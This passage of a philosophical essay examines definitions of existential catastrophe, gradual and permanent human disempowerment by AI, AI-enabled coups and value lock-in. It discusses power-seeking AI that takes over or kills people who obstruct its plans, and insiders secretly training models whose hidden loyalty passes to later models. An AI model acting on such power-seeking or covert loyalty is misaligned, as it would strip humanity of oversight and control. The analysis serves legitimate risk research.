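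This is a considerable improvement, but it leaves much unsettled, including whose probabilities determine the expected value and what it means for an event to "cause" the loss. Greaves works through both questions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*.

### Value lost in fact

Greaves defines an existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as premature human extinction, or worse. She measures the value of humanity's future as the difference that immediate, painless extinction would make. This excludes anything our extinction wouldn't affect, such as the pleasures of aliens who never encounter us.

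Under the simplest definition of this kind, an event is an existential catastrophe if it actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. People living through a takeover could not be sure whether it qualified, because a dictatorship that looked permanent might fall after ten years. Greaves does not regard this as a serious fault. People could still judge the chance that a takeover would be permanent and try to prevent it.

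Her harder case is an ordinary act of kindness, helping someone across the road. The small delay affects when various people get home, and eventually which children are born. A century later, someone who would otherwise never have existed sets up a permanent world dictatorship. Helping the pedestrian caused an enormous loss, so by this definition it was an existential catastrophe.

Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange" but mostly harmless. Refusing to help might equally have led to a dictatorship by some other unforeseeable route, so the verdict gives nobody a reason not to help. Still, she looks for a way to avoid the verdict. One option is to count only the harm that is part of the event itself, as the deaths in the Boxing Day tsunami were. But on this view, most of what makes extinction so bad is the loss of everything that would have come afterwards, so the restriction would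 exclude the clearest examples of existential catastrophe. A more promising option is to require that the loss be reasonably predictable, which is already close to a definition based on expected value.

### Secret lock-in

Greaves's expected-value definition uses evidential probabilities, which are the probabilities that a body of evidence supports, regardless of how confident anyone feels. To apply it, an evaluator must suppose that an event happens and ask what the future would then be worth. Checking whether the expected value falls after the event is not enough, because nobody remains after extinction to revise an expectation, and a dictatorship could become permanent without giving its subjects any evidence that it had.

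Philosophers distinguish two ways of doing this. In **conditioning**, the evaluator treats the event as new information, discards every possibility in which it doesn't happen, and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they total 100%. In **counterfactual imaging**, the evaluator treats the event as a change to the world and moves each possibility's probability, unchanged, to whatever would result if the event happened there, without reasoning backwards to what might have caused it.

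Conditioning and imaging give different results for a barometer. Conditioning gives the result that someone who learns the needle has dropped should expect a storm. Imaging gives the result that the weather would stay the same if someone pushed the needle down.

Greaves applies the distinction to a case she calls Secret Lock-in. A dictatorship uses powerful AI to take over the world and make its rule permanent. Only the inner circle knows the rule is permanent, and everyone else reasonably hopes that the resistance will win. Intuitively, the takeover was the catastrophe, and if humanity discovered the truth, it would only be learning of a catastrophe that had already happened.

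An invented example shows how the two methods differ. Suppose the evidence before the discovery supports a 10% chance that the regime is permanent, making the future worth 0, and a 90% chance that it will fall, making the future worth 100. On that evidence, the expected value is 90. Convincing proof of permanence would rarely turn up unless the regime really was permanent, so conditioning on the discovery makes permanence almost certain. The expected value then drops close to zero, and the discovery itself counts as an existential catastrophe.

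With imaging, finding the proof does not affect the regime. In the 90% of cases where it was going to fall, it still falls, and people have come across misleading evidence, so the expected value stays at 90. Imaging on the takeover does lower the expected value, because a takeover makes the future worse instead of only revealing that it will be bad. This is why Greaves prefers imaging.

Her preference is mild. She notes that counting the discovery as a catastrophe would not lead anyone to waste resources, because people could not reduce the chance of that bad news without also reducing the chance of good news about the regime.

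Imaging also gives an odd result for past events. If everyone has known since 2010 that a permanent dictatorship took over that year, their probabilities in 2023 already reflect it. Supposing that the takeover happened doesn't change those probabilities, so it seems not to be a catastrophe. Greaves suggests that people who call it one are judging it by the evidence available before it happened. This seems right, and it matches how people talk about other disasters.

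Another solution is to use objective chances, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord do. A regime's chance of lasting for ever could be close to 100% even if nobody knew it. But if the laws of physics are deterministic, whatever happens always had a 100% chance of happening, so chances between 0% and 100% would have to come from a less detailed description of the world. Greaves gives the example of President Kennedy, who put the chance of all-out war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". She thinks this approach could work, but she prefers evidential probabilities because they avoid having to choose between the levels of description that biology, psychology or social science might supply.

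### The formula

Greaves's definition can now be put in symbols. Let E be the expected value of the future on present evidence, E(C) its expected value on the supposition that event C happens, and E(X) its expected value on the supposition that humanity goes extinct immediately but painlessly. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

E − E(C) > α × [E − E(X)]

where α is a large fraction below 1. In words, C qualifies if the expected value it removes exceeds a fraction α of what immediate extinction would remove. Greaves suggests 0.9 for α and says that 0.5 would also be reasonable.

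If extinction has a value of 0 and the present expectation is 100, extinction would remove 100. An event must therefore remove more than 90 to qualify at α = 0.9, and more than 50 to qualify at α = 0.5. An event that leaves 5 removes 95 and qualifies at both thresholds, while one that leaves 30 removes 70 and qualifies only at α = 0.5. A dictatorship that produces nothing of value, but from which humanity has a 1% chance of returning to its old prospects, leaves an expectation of 1, so it qualifies at both thresholds.

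Greaves's preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent. She imagines a powerful sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all, after which the world returns to normal. Without the permanence requirement, this would count as equivalent to extinction under the formula if there were enough victims, even though the future after 2200 would be as good as before. She does not consider the case any less terrible, but excludes it to keep attention on the dangers people actually face, none of which takes this form.

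The formula has trouble with gradual change. Suppose five separate events each remove 40% of the remaining expected value. None of them qualifies even at α = 0.5, yet together they reduce an initial value of 100 to about 8, which qualifies at α = 0.9. Someone worried about the slow loss of human influence can fairly reply that the five steps are one long event, but then whether the losses count as a catastrophe depends on how people divide history into events.

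### What "potential" could mean

Greaves thinks definitions based on potential are sound only if "potential" means expected value. She considers two other meanings, which Ord discusses in a note.

One meaning of "potential" is the value of the best future that remains possible. Greaves objects that almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity. The definition also fails in a more realistic case. If a world dictatorship has a 1% chance of falling, the best future is still possible, so by this definition humanity's potential is intact and no catastrophe has occurred.

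Humanity's "potential" can also mean what humanity could expect if it acted as well as possible from now on. But people worry about permanent dictatorship because they don't expect humanity to act that well. If the definition assumes that humanity will, it leaves out such cases.

These objections are convincing, but they don't show that people who speak of lost potential already mean lost expected value. Suppose the best possible future is worth 1,000 but very unlikely, and the future's expected value is now 100.

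| Event | Best future still possible | Expected value | Catastrophe by best future (α = 0.9)? | Catastrophe by expected value (α = 0.9)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1,000 | 100 | – | – |
| A worthless dictatorship takes over, with a 1% chance of a return to the old prospects | 1,000 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Humanity settles for good on a future worth 90 | 90 | 90 | Yes | No |

The last row is a version of future 5. Its people have given up 91% of the value that was possible but only 10% of the value anyone had reason to expect. Ord's remark about fixing the present state of the world for ever suggests that he would call this a catastrophe, but under Greaves's formula it is a small loss. Anyone who thinks that even free and prosperous societies will probably fall far short of the best therefore has to choose between measuring loss against what was possible and measuring it against what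 was expected, because the expected value already takes a foreseen shortfall into account.

### Existential hope

Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that if people compare every outcome with the most optimistic one, then failing to get an extraordinary piece of good luck counts as a catastrophe. They prefer to call the good luck an **existential eucatastrophe**, an event after which there is much more expected value than before, and they call the chance of one "existential hope". J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.

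"Existential Risk and Existential Hope: Definitions" uses the term "existential eucatastrophe" for an event that greatly increases the expected value of the future. Its main past example is the origin of life, and it adds multicellular life and intelligence if these were not bound to appear. Greaves adds the industrial revolution as a plausible case and lists friendly advanced AI among possible future ones. An unlikely escape from a world dictatorship would also qualify. The dictatorship's takeover would still have been an existential catastrophe, but the escape would have made up for it.

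Working toward a good outcome and working to prevent a bad one often involve the same actions. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to lead to a future worth 190 or one worth 10, giving an expected value of 100. Success would raise that value by 90 and failure would lower it by the same amount, and anything that makes success more likely serves both aims. If success were already 99% likely, the expected value would be about 188. Success would then add less than 2, while failure would still be a disaster, removing about 178.

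Greaves also points out that people naturally call the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet an event, but not humanity never building one. The settlement could therefore be a eucatastrophe without its absence being a catastrophe. The idea has had some influence since. SJ Beard of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published a monograph on it in 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Existential hope*.

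### Where to set α

Neither 0.9 nor 0.5 is clearly the right fraction of lost potential to use as the threshold. Greaves accepts this and says the vagueness is desirable, because the ordinary idea of an existential catastrophe is vague in the same way. That is a good defence of the definition as an account of what people mean, but it helps less when people estimate the probability of such a catastrophe. Two forecasters who use 0.9 and 0.5 can agree on the probability and value of every possible future and still report very different risks, because only the one using 0.5 counts futures that keep between 10% and 50% of humanity's potential. Ord's requirement that very little potential remain suggests a high threshold, but he gives no number.

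### Whose values?

Whether an outcome is an existential catastrophe also depends on what the evaluator thinks is good. In 2002, Bostrom considered the view that a desirable future must include as many as possible of the people now alive, with greatly extended lives. On that view, even a peaceful and successful transition to such a future in eighty years' time would be an existential disaster, because most of those people would have died before the transition. The delay hardly matters if the people now alive are given no special weight.

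*Democratising Risk* criticises the whole field for using abstract and ambiguous definitions. It argues that these often hide moral and empirical assumptions, which then affect which risks researchers prioritise and what policies they recommend. Its proposed remedies include democratic deliberation and separating the study of catastrophes from the ethics of human extinction.

The charge of hiding assumptions does not fit Bostrom's 2013 paper well, because he says that flawed realisation and subsequent ruination depend on value judgments, while extinction and permanent stagnation do not. He also thinks some of these judgments are easy. Almost everyone would agree that humanity had failed if a small population lived miserably in a ruined ecosystem while powerful technology lay unused. But many futures involving AI are harder to judge, as the dispute over future 2 shows, and the criticism is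 stronger for those futures.

Greaves doubts that a purely factual definition would remove the disagreement. Under an evaluative definition, people with different values agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but disagree on which events qualify. A factual definition would let them agree on which events qualify, but they would still disagree on how bad those events were. She sees no clear advantage in either type of definition. However, a factual definition does have an advantage for a public body that has to monitor or forecast these events, because its staff can agree on what to look for without first agreeing on ethics.

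### When extinction is a poor benchmark

Greaves's formula works only if premature extinction would be enormously bad, and she acknowledges that many people deny this. On some person-affecting views, people who are never born lose nothing. Some people give far more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, and others think humans harm animals so much that the world would be better off without us.

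The formula fails when extinction is worth nearly as much as the present expectation, or more. If the present expectation is 100 and extinction is worth 95, extinction removes only 5, so at α = 0.9 any permanent loss above 4.5 counts as an existential catastrophe. If extinction is worth 110, the right-hand side of the formula becomes negative, so even an event that changes nothing would qualify.

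Greaves replies that people who think extinction is not so bad still need the concept of existential catastrophe, since many of them would regard a permanent world dictatorship as one of the worst possible disasters. They would need a different benchmark, depending on why they hold that view. Someone who holds it because of the harm humans do to animals could judge an event only by how much of the value of human lives it destroys. She offers no benchmark for the other views.

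Bostrom's 2013 definition avoids the problem because it counts every premature extinction, including any that would be fairly harmless under a particular theory of value. Under this definition, an existential catastrophe need not be bad. Bostrom writes that one could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain to happen.

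## Permanent human disempowerment

Measuring a catastrophe by lost potential requires estimating what the future would otherwise have been worth. Many people who worry about AI have a simpler fear, that humanity will permanently lose meaningful influence over its own future. On this view, that loss is the catastrophe, even if nobody dies.

Humanity could permanently lose control over its future either by going extinct or by surviving in roughly the position of chimpanzees today. Humans determine where chimpanzees can live and whether they survive, and chimpanzees have almost no influence on those decisions.

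### Losing power and losing value

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the argument for existential risk from AI into six premises about the years up to 2070. The first three are that companies will be able to build AI systems that make plans and understand how power works, will have strong incentives to build them, and will find it hard to make them safe. The fourth is that some of these systems will seek power in unintended ways and together do more than a trillion dollars of damage. The fifth is that this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. Carlsmith treats the claim that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe as a separate, sixth premise.

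Carlsmith separates the prediction that AI systems will disempower humanity from the judgment that this would be a catastrophe, because someone could accept the first and reject the second. They might expect AI systems to take over and build a good future, perhaps because the systems would be conscious and happy or would share some human values. Carlsmith rejects one argument for this optimism, that sufficiently intelligent minds will all discover and follow the same true morality, but leaves the others mostly open.

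For Carlsmith, human disempowerment doesn't depend on the number of AI systems. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and many later works concentrate on a single machine that comes to dominate the world, but Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are powerless today even though no single person or institution rules the world. Thousands of rival AI systems could likewise leave humans as powerless as a single system could.

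Disempowerment could also lead to extinction. Carlsmith notes that killing people might be useful to an AI if they threatened its plans or competed with it for resources. People who find that reasoning strong will expect extinction to be the most likely form of disempowerment, so distinguishing between the two will have little practical use for them. The distinction matters much more to people who expect AI systems to become so dominant that humans no longer threaten them.

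### How people could lose influence gradually

In Carlsmith's argument, AI systems seek power because their objectives are flawed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose their influence even without such flaws. They say that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well mainly because none of them could function without people. Voting and consumer choice also help, but less than this dependence, which is easy to overlook because no society has ever existed without it.

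The mechanism is clearest in the economy. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People earn money by working, and firms produce what those people will buy. If AI does nearly all the work better and more cheaply, most of the money stops going to workers. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't. Students and employers also speed up the change by no longer investing in skills that they expect machines to take over. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so automation could seem beneficial in its early years.

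Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* from *absolute* disempowerment. In the relative form, which is milder, people may grow richer through investments or state payments while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In the absolute form, people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Culture has also depended on people, because ideas needed people to hold and spread them. An idea that ruined the communities holding it therefore tended to disappear with them. AI can now write, spread and respond to ideas itself. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this text went into the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could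 then produce similar behaviour in a model from another company. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines reproduce it easily, regardless of whether it benefits people.

States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has helped push governments to provide schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator relies on guards who might refuse an order. A government that is funded by taxes on AI profits and has automated its police and army loses much of its reason to listen to its citizens. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to recommend, write and explain laws.

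Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy state to correct a bad economy, or the reverse, can just move the problem. If machines take most jobs and the state pays everyone an income, for example, people come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

Human disempowerment could happen without anyone planning it. Companies lobby against rules that would cut their profits, governments try to keep up with rival governments, and some people want to have an AI partner without being stigmatized.

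### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that these scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, and describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. But people act on what they expect. Bank customers who think their bank is about to fail withdraw their savings, and the bank fails even if it was sound. Similarly, people who expect AI to disempower them may organise against it long before it can.

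Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice that they were losing power and coordinate to prevent it. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and that those who resist would lose out to those who do not. But competition does not always overcome resistance. Carlsmith notes that accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, and that ethical objections have largely prevented human cloning. He also gives the less encouraging example of climate change, which has continued to worsen even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s. Climate change seems the closer parallel to AI, because no country lost an economic or military lead by avoiding human cloning, but a country might lose one by holding back on AI.

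*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the argument about states to argue for taxing AI soon. It compares a government funded by AI with a *rentier state*, one that lives on income from a resource such as oil instead of on its citizens' work, and concludes that governments have to introduce a tax before they lose their incentive to look after people. The paper wrongly claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say, which makes them better examples of relative disempowerment than of destitution. The remedy also has a problem, because a government that lived on the new tax would depend on AI revenue, the condition Kulveit and colleagues warn about.

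### When the loss becomes permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a state in which surviving humans have lost meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic means of regaining it. Depending on machines or temporarily delegating decisions to them does not meet this definition. For example, a country that lets AI run its power grid has only delegated the job if it could still train engineers and take the grid back. Under the paper's definition, disempowered people could still hold formal authority, like a king who signs laws he cannot refuse.

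The paper distinguishes how much influence people have at a given moment from the probability that they will lose it permanently. A nation under military occupation has little influence but may well recover it, while a prosperous democracy could still be holding free elections when its permanent loss of power is already almost certain. Measuring present influence would therefore give poor warning of permanent disempowerment, and it also requires judging whose influence matters and which kinds.

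It is harder to say when the loss would become irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues call it "effectively irreversible", but they leave the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised to future research. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a gradual loss of control in which small disruptions weaken society until one critical event sets off a catastrophe, and that event would provide a date. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario needs no such event, and people in it might not notice the turning point even afterwards. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar point about armed forces, where humans could give up authority through subtle steps that nobody detects in time. It adds that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it.

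The automation of police and armies looks like the most likely point of no return among the changes that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Strikes, mutinies and revolutions work by withdrawing something rulers need. Once machines can grow food, run factories and put down protests, people have nothing left to withdraw. They could then regain power only if whoever controlled the machines, or the machines themselves, decided to return it.

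Such an arrangement isn't necessarily disempowerment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. An airline passenger doesn't control the plane but still chooses where to go. By this reasoning, people ruled by machines would have kept what matters if the machines reliably changed course whenever humanity changed its mind. But people would need good evidence that the machines would comply even with inconvenient requests, and they couldn't test this safely once they could no longer overrule the machines.

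### Whether consent matters

Carlsmith is concerned with unintentional disempowerment. He does not claim that humans have a deep right to rule over the machines they build. Some AI systems may have interests that count morally, and even just claims to political rights, so sharing power with them may eventually be right. But he wants humanity to make that choice "on purpose, with full knowledge of what we were doing and why". His worry therefore covers future 3, where AI systems take power by force, but not a well-informed version of future 2, where humans willingly give up power.

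Gradual disempowerment is difficult to classify by consent, because people might agree to every step without ever agreeing to the result. A firm chooses to automate, a voter chooses a party that promises growth, and a lonely person chooses an AI companion, but none of them chooses to end human influence. By Carlsmith's standard, this outcome is unintentional. It still falls outside his six-premise argument if nothing was wrong with the AI systems' objectives, so his definition of the outcome is broader than his account of how it might happen.

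Vladimir Nesov, who wrote the essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, thinks consent is the wrong test. An AI economy far more capable than people could acquire nearly everything through lawful trades and agreements, so Nesov looks only at what people have at the end. His suspicion of such agreements is reasonable, but his test treats a fair sale and an armed robbery alike if they leave people with the same amount. Many people would object to the force in future 3 even if it had left humans with half the galaxies.

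Future 2 is a less clear case under Nesov's approach. He defines "the future of humanity" as everything that grows out of present human civilisation, which in the distant future might include few biological humans or none. This definition excludes alien AI systems unless people would, on reflection, endorse them as a good part of that future. If people would endorse the AI descendants in future 2, humanity in his sense would still be in charge.

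### Are most people already disempowered?

*Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) argues that the typical person would lose nothing if humans were disempowered. If she left her job, someone much like her would fill it. Her vote almost never decides an election, her purchases don't affect prices, and no one asked her whether she wanted smartphones or whether her work should move abroad. Even her children end up with beliefs she did not choose. Yet she is reasonably happy, because she finds meaning in her family, friends and hobbies. On this view, it is unclear why she should care whether the officials who ignore her are humans or machines.

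As a description of one person's life, this is largely right. It explains why many people find talk of humanity "losing control" puzzling, and why a promise of comfort might reassure them. But people who have no power individually can have a great deal together. Workers can jointly shut down a railway, and shoppers as a group determine what a supermarket stocks. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove this dependence on people as a group, which benefits the typical person every day without her exercising any power of her own. The essay concedes that the change would be "certainly very bad" from the viewpoint of a unified humanity, but it underestimates how much the individual's comfort has depended on that collective position.

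A related argument is that losing power is an ordinary part of progress. Commenting on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues in January 2025, Matthew Barnett raised the possibility that gradual, peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial point of view. He compared it to the decline of the aristocracy during the industrial revolution, which few people now regret. The essay makes the same comparison and adds that the aristocrats' descendants benefited from the change. They are still richer than average and have electricity and modern medicine, which their powerful ancestors lacked.

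The comparison overlooks that the aristocrats lost power to other humans, in a society that still depended on human work and was built around human needs. They could take jobs and vote like everyone else, and the people who displaced them needed the same breathable air. Humans who lost power to machines could not count on any of this.

### Is a comfortable Earth enough?

Nesov separates three outcomes that people often conflate when they talk about "doom". The worst is extinction. The next is permanent disempowerment, which may be comfortable. The best is what he calls eutopia, in which people have the resources and freedom to grow as capable as any AI if they wish, with no fixed limit. He thinks people misunderstand each other without these distinctions. Someone who expects a pleasant life under AI rule will dismiss a warning about extinction and also see no reason to hold out for eutopia.

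Nesov considers comfortable disempowerment a likely result of the present course of AI development. Farm animals suffer because people get something out of them, but a superintelligence would have no use for human labour and so would gain nothing by treating people badly. With advanced enough technology, giving them a good life would take only a tiny amount of matter. The AI systems would need to care about humans only slightly, about as much as people would care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses that they could save using almost none of their resources. He thinks that training on human writing might make AI systems care that much.

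Readers of the essay doubted that such a balance would hold. One argued that systems that valued people slightly less would find a better use for the resources, while systems that valued them slightly more would share real power. Another repeated Yudkowsky's comparison between machines and billionaires. If machines enclosed the Sun in solar collectors, leaving a gap to light the Earth would take about as small a share of their resources as a couple of dollars is of a billionaire's wealth, but billionaires don't give a couple of dollars to everyone who wants them. Nesov replied that humanity as a whole is a much more conspicuous cause than any one person, and that this time the machines really could spare the resources to save it. People do spend something on endangered species, but they have also let many die out.

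He also conceded that a sufficiently stingy superintelligence might let everyone now alive die and later recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives. In his terms, this would preserve the future of humanity, even though about eight billion people would die. A definition based only on humanity's long-run prospects can therefore leave out an atrocity.

Nesov thinks the comfortable survivors would permanently lose the chance to grow to the level of the AI systems in charge. However wisely those systems run things, a given amount of matter supports only so much computation, and people would have only a tiny share. In the very distant future, when usable energy runs low, a small share would also limit how long people and their civilisation could last. He therefore judges disempowerment by whether individual humans end up with at least whole stars, or the equivalent in computing power,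 for far longer than trillions of years.

Humanity could pass this test, extravagant as it sounds, even if AI systems owned almost everything. The 2025 essay argues that a billionth of the stars would be ample for humanity. It assumes the observable universe contains between 200 billion and a trillion galaxies and concludes that a billionth would be hundreds of galaxies. Nesov puts the number of reachable galaxies at about four billion, and a billionth of those is about four. If each has 100 billion stars, that is still around 50 stars for every person now alive, enough to pass Nesov's test at least until the population grew. The two writers disagree more about whether people should settle for whatever they are given than about how much is enough.

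The essay also cautions that humans might not receive even that. If one superintelligence ended up with everything, it would have no incentive to give people anything unless its makers had aligned it. If many AI systems competed fiercely, the competition would gradually eliminate any share set aside for humans. The hopeful case is between these two, with many AI systems that cooperate and have resources to spare. They might respect human property because they relied on the same rules among themselves, and the smaller the human share became, the less they would gain by seizing it. Rich countries spend around 30% of GDP on welfare and about 0.1% on foreign aid, so AI systems with even a small fraction of human generosity would give people far more than a billionth.

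Future 3 leaves humans with far less than either writer's threshold, because they keep one planet and the AI systems hold everything else for good. It is plainly disempowerment by Nesov's test. Carlsmith's definition covers it too, though how bad it is overall depends partly on what the AI systems do with the rest. Someone who cares mainly about people already alive, and who sees no loss if other happy people never come to exist, could reasonably call it a good outcome, since a safe and wealthy Earth is better than anything most humans have ever had.

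Even so, that person has a reason to care about power. We stipulated that people in Future 3 stay comfortable, but the people living in it would have no guarantee of that. They would depend on systems that had already taken power by force to keep treating them well, and they could do nothing if the systems stopped.

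## Curtailed potential under human control

Humanity could also lose most of its potential while humans stay in charge. In future 4, a few people use obedient AI to rule everyone else forever. In future 5, a free society settles for a fraction of what it could have had.

### Seizing power without followers

People who want to seize power need the cooperation of others as much as established rulers do. In August 1991, the hardliners who tried to take over the Soviet Union gave up after three days, partly because army units would not storm the Russian parliament.

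Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in a 2025 report for Forethought, a research non-profit in Oxford, that AI could remove this obstacle even in established democracies. A head of government could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey him instead of the law. An insider at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve him, and the model could pass on this loyalty to later models it helps to build. An army that bought those models would unknowingly be arming systems loyal to him. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves, giving them the equivalent of a huge staff of planners, hackers and weapons designers while their opponents had nothing comparable.

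A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about the report, argued that anyone who attempts such a coup makes it much easier for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves. The plotters have to trust the AI systems to carry out the seizure, and they can't easily use other people to keep those systems in check. Someone aiming for future 4 might therefore bring about future 3 instead.

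### Why such a regime might last

Past regimes fell for reasons that might not apply to this one. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, lists the main ones. Foreign powers invade, as when the Allies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Leaders age and die, and their successors want different things. New technology spreads new ideas, as the printing press helped spread Protestantism. Soldiers and police change sides.

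The report argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would let a dominant regime deal with threats to its rule. A regime that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies. Its AI systems would not age, and loyal ones would not change sides.

A regime with AGI would still have to remember what its founders wanted. A written constitution is a poor guide to questions its authors never considered, but the regime could preserve a mind that knew the founders' views in detail and ask it about each new case. It could keep copies of that mind in many places and correct errors by comparing them, so that only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

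AI systems that keep learning pose a greater difficulty because their values might gradually change. The regime could guard against this by starting up an unaltered copy of the original system whenever an important decision arose, or by briefing several copies differently and having them debate the answer. If that wasn't enough, it could forbid the kinds of reasoning that might change a system's values, which would mean stopping philosophy and perhaps science.

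Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a long-lasting regime is feasible but leave open how likely it is. They assume that engineers can align AGI with a chosen set of values, and that the regime starts out backed by most of the world's economic and military power. They are most confident that a regime could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could give up growth and new technology. They also think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens, but admit that they can't identify and rule out every source of drift.

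The loyalty of the security forces matters more to this argument than the rulers' lifespan. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited in the report, suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Supporters of the argument have been most willing to question its claim of permanence. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* called the blog's own earlier discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. The Forethought report has since filled much of that gap, but its evidence still consists of arguments about machines that nobody has built. MacAskill lists AGI-enforced institutions and a global concentration of power among the events that could shape the future permanently, but writes in *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* that he is "not very confident"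 they will occur.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider a feature of the future locked in once its long-run outcome, previously uncertain, has become much less uncertain, whether or not anyone could still change it. The people in future 5 might always be free to choose something better and yet be almost certain never to do so. Their future would be locked in under this definition, but not under one that requires change to be impossible.

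### Could a dictator choose well?

A permanent dictatorship would be terrible for the people it oppressed, but how much of humanity's potential it destroyed would depend on what its rulers did with the world. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) reports that a surprising number of readers of its drafts thought even a global dictator might do well. They reasoned that, with superintelligent advisers and plenty of time, he would discover what makes a future valuable, come to want it, and bring it about.

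The essay gives reasons to doubt this. Politicians choose advisers who already share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, and a dictator could use his machines the same way. He might also hear a sound moral argument and ignore it. People who seize power by force seem especially unlikely to welcome proof that they are wrong. And if only a few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them will have the right values to begin with.

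Most of these doubts also apply to societies without a dictator.

### How a free society could fall short

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how much of the achievable value a free and prosperous civilisation would realise. They call a future "best feasible" if it is as good as the top one in ten thousand of the ways things could go. A "mostly-great" future has at least half of that value, and a near-best one, or eutopia, has at least 90%.

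They measure a future's value by comparing it with gambles, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. A future is worth less than 0.5 if a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than getting that future for certain. They admit that it isn't intuitively obvious that many pleasant futures would be worth less than 0.5.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main example is a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live on Earth and beyond it at any one time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. There is no war, nature has recovered, and animals and artificial beings hardly suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this society could still lose most of what was possible through a moral mistake that its inhabitants never notice, even though most people would call it an excellent outcome.

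Such mistakes have been common. For most of history since the invention of farming, people lived in societies that practised slavery, the subjection of women or cruel punishment, and many of them, including some of the victims, didn't see that this was wrong. A future society might make mistakes such as these:

- It might treat digital minds as property, leaving them much worse off than they could have been. It might instead give them full voting rights, and they would soon outnumber humans and control society, which would be a disaster if human values matter specially.
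- It might fill the world with beings in constant bliss who have no friendships or knowledge, when those things also matter. Or it might pursue friendship and knowledge when only bliss matters.
- It might give distant stars to whoever reaches them first, which could leave nearly all the resources humanity will ever have with a few owners.
- It might stay small when a larger population of happy people would be better.

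The essay argues that no choice is safe on every reasonable moral view, and that people could be content after choosing badly. It leaves open which answers are right.

### When the factors multiply

One mistake can do so much damage if the things that make a future good multiply each other instead of adding up. Suppose there are five, such as happiness, freedom, variety, fairness and the number of people, and a society achieves 60% of the best possible level of each. If they simply added up with equal weights, the future would have 60% of the greatest possible value. If they multiply, it has

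0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.08

or about 8%. A society that did perfectly on four factors and reached 10% on the other would have just 10%. To get above half, a society that did equally well on all five would need about 87% on each.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a random version of the model, in which each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. With five factors, the average future has a value of about 0.03. Three-quarters of futures fall below 0.034, and one in a thousand exceeds about 0.48.

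These results depend heavily on the factors being independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well might also be wise about population and the use of space. In the extreme case where all five factors always have the same score, the average product rises to about 0.17, and the chance that the product exceeds one half rises from less than 0.1% to about 13%. Real factors would presumably fall between independence and perfect correlation, so the model illustrates how a good society could fall far short but doesn't provide an estimate of how often that would happen.

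*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a mostly sympathetic critique, points out that numbers between 0 and 1 also cannot represent a future worse than nothing, such as one in which people spread suffering wild animals across the universe. Nobody knows how many factors there are, but the critique adds that if there were hundreds, the average value would be so close to zero that improving the future would matter astronomically more than surviving to see it.

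### Would people agree on what is good?

Even if few possible futures are very good, people could still reach one by aiming for it, just as engineers build aircraft although very few arrangements of metal can fly. *Convergence and Compromise* therefore considers whether future people would come to agree on what is good and pursue it.

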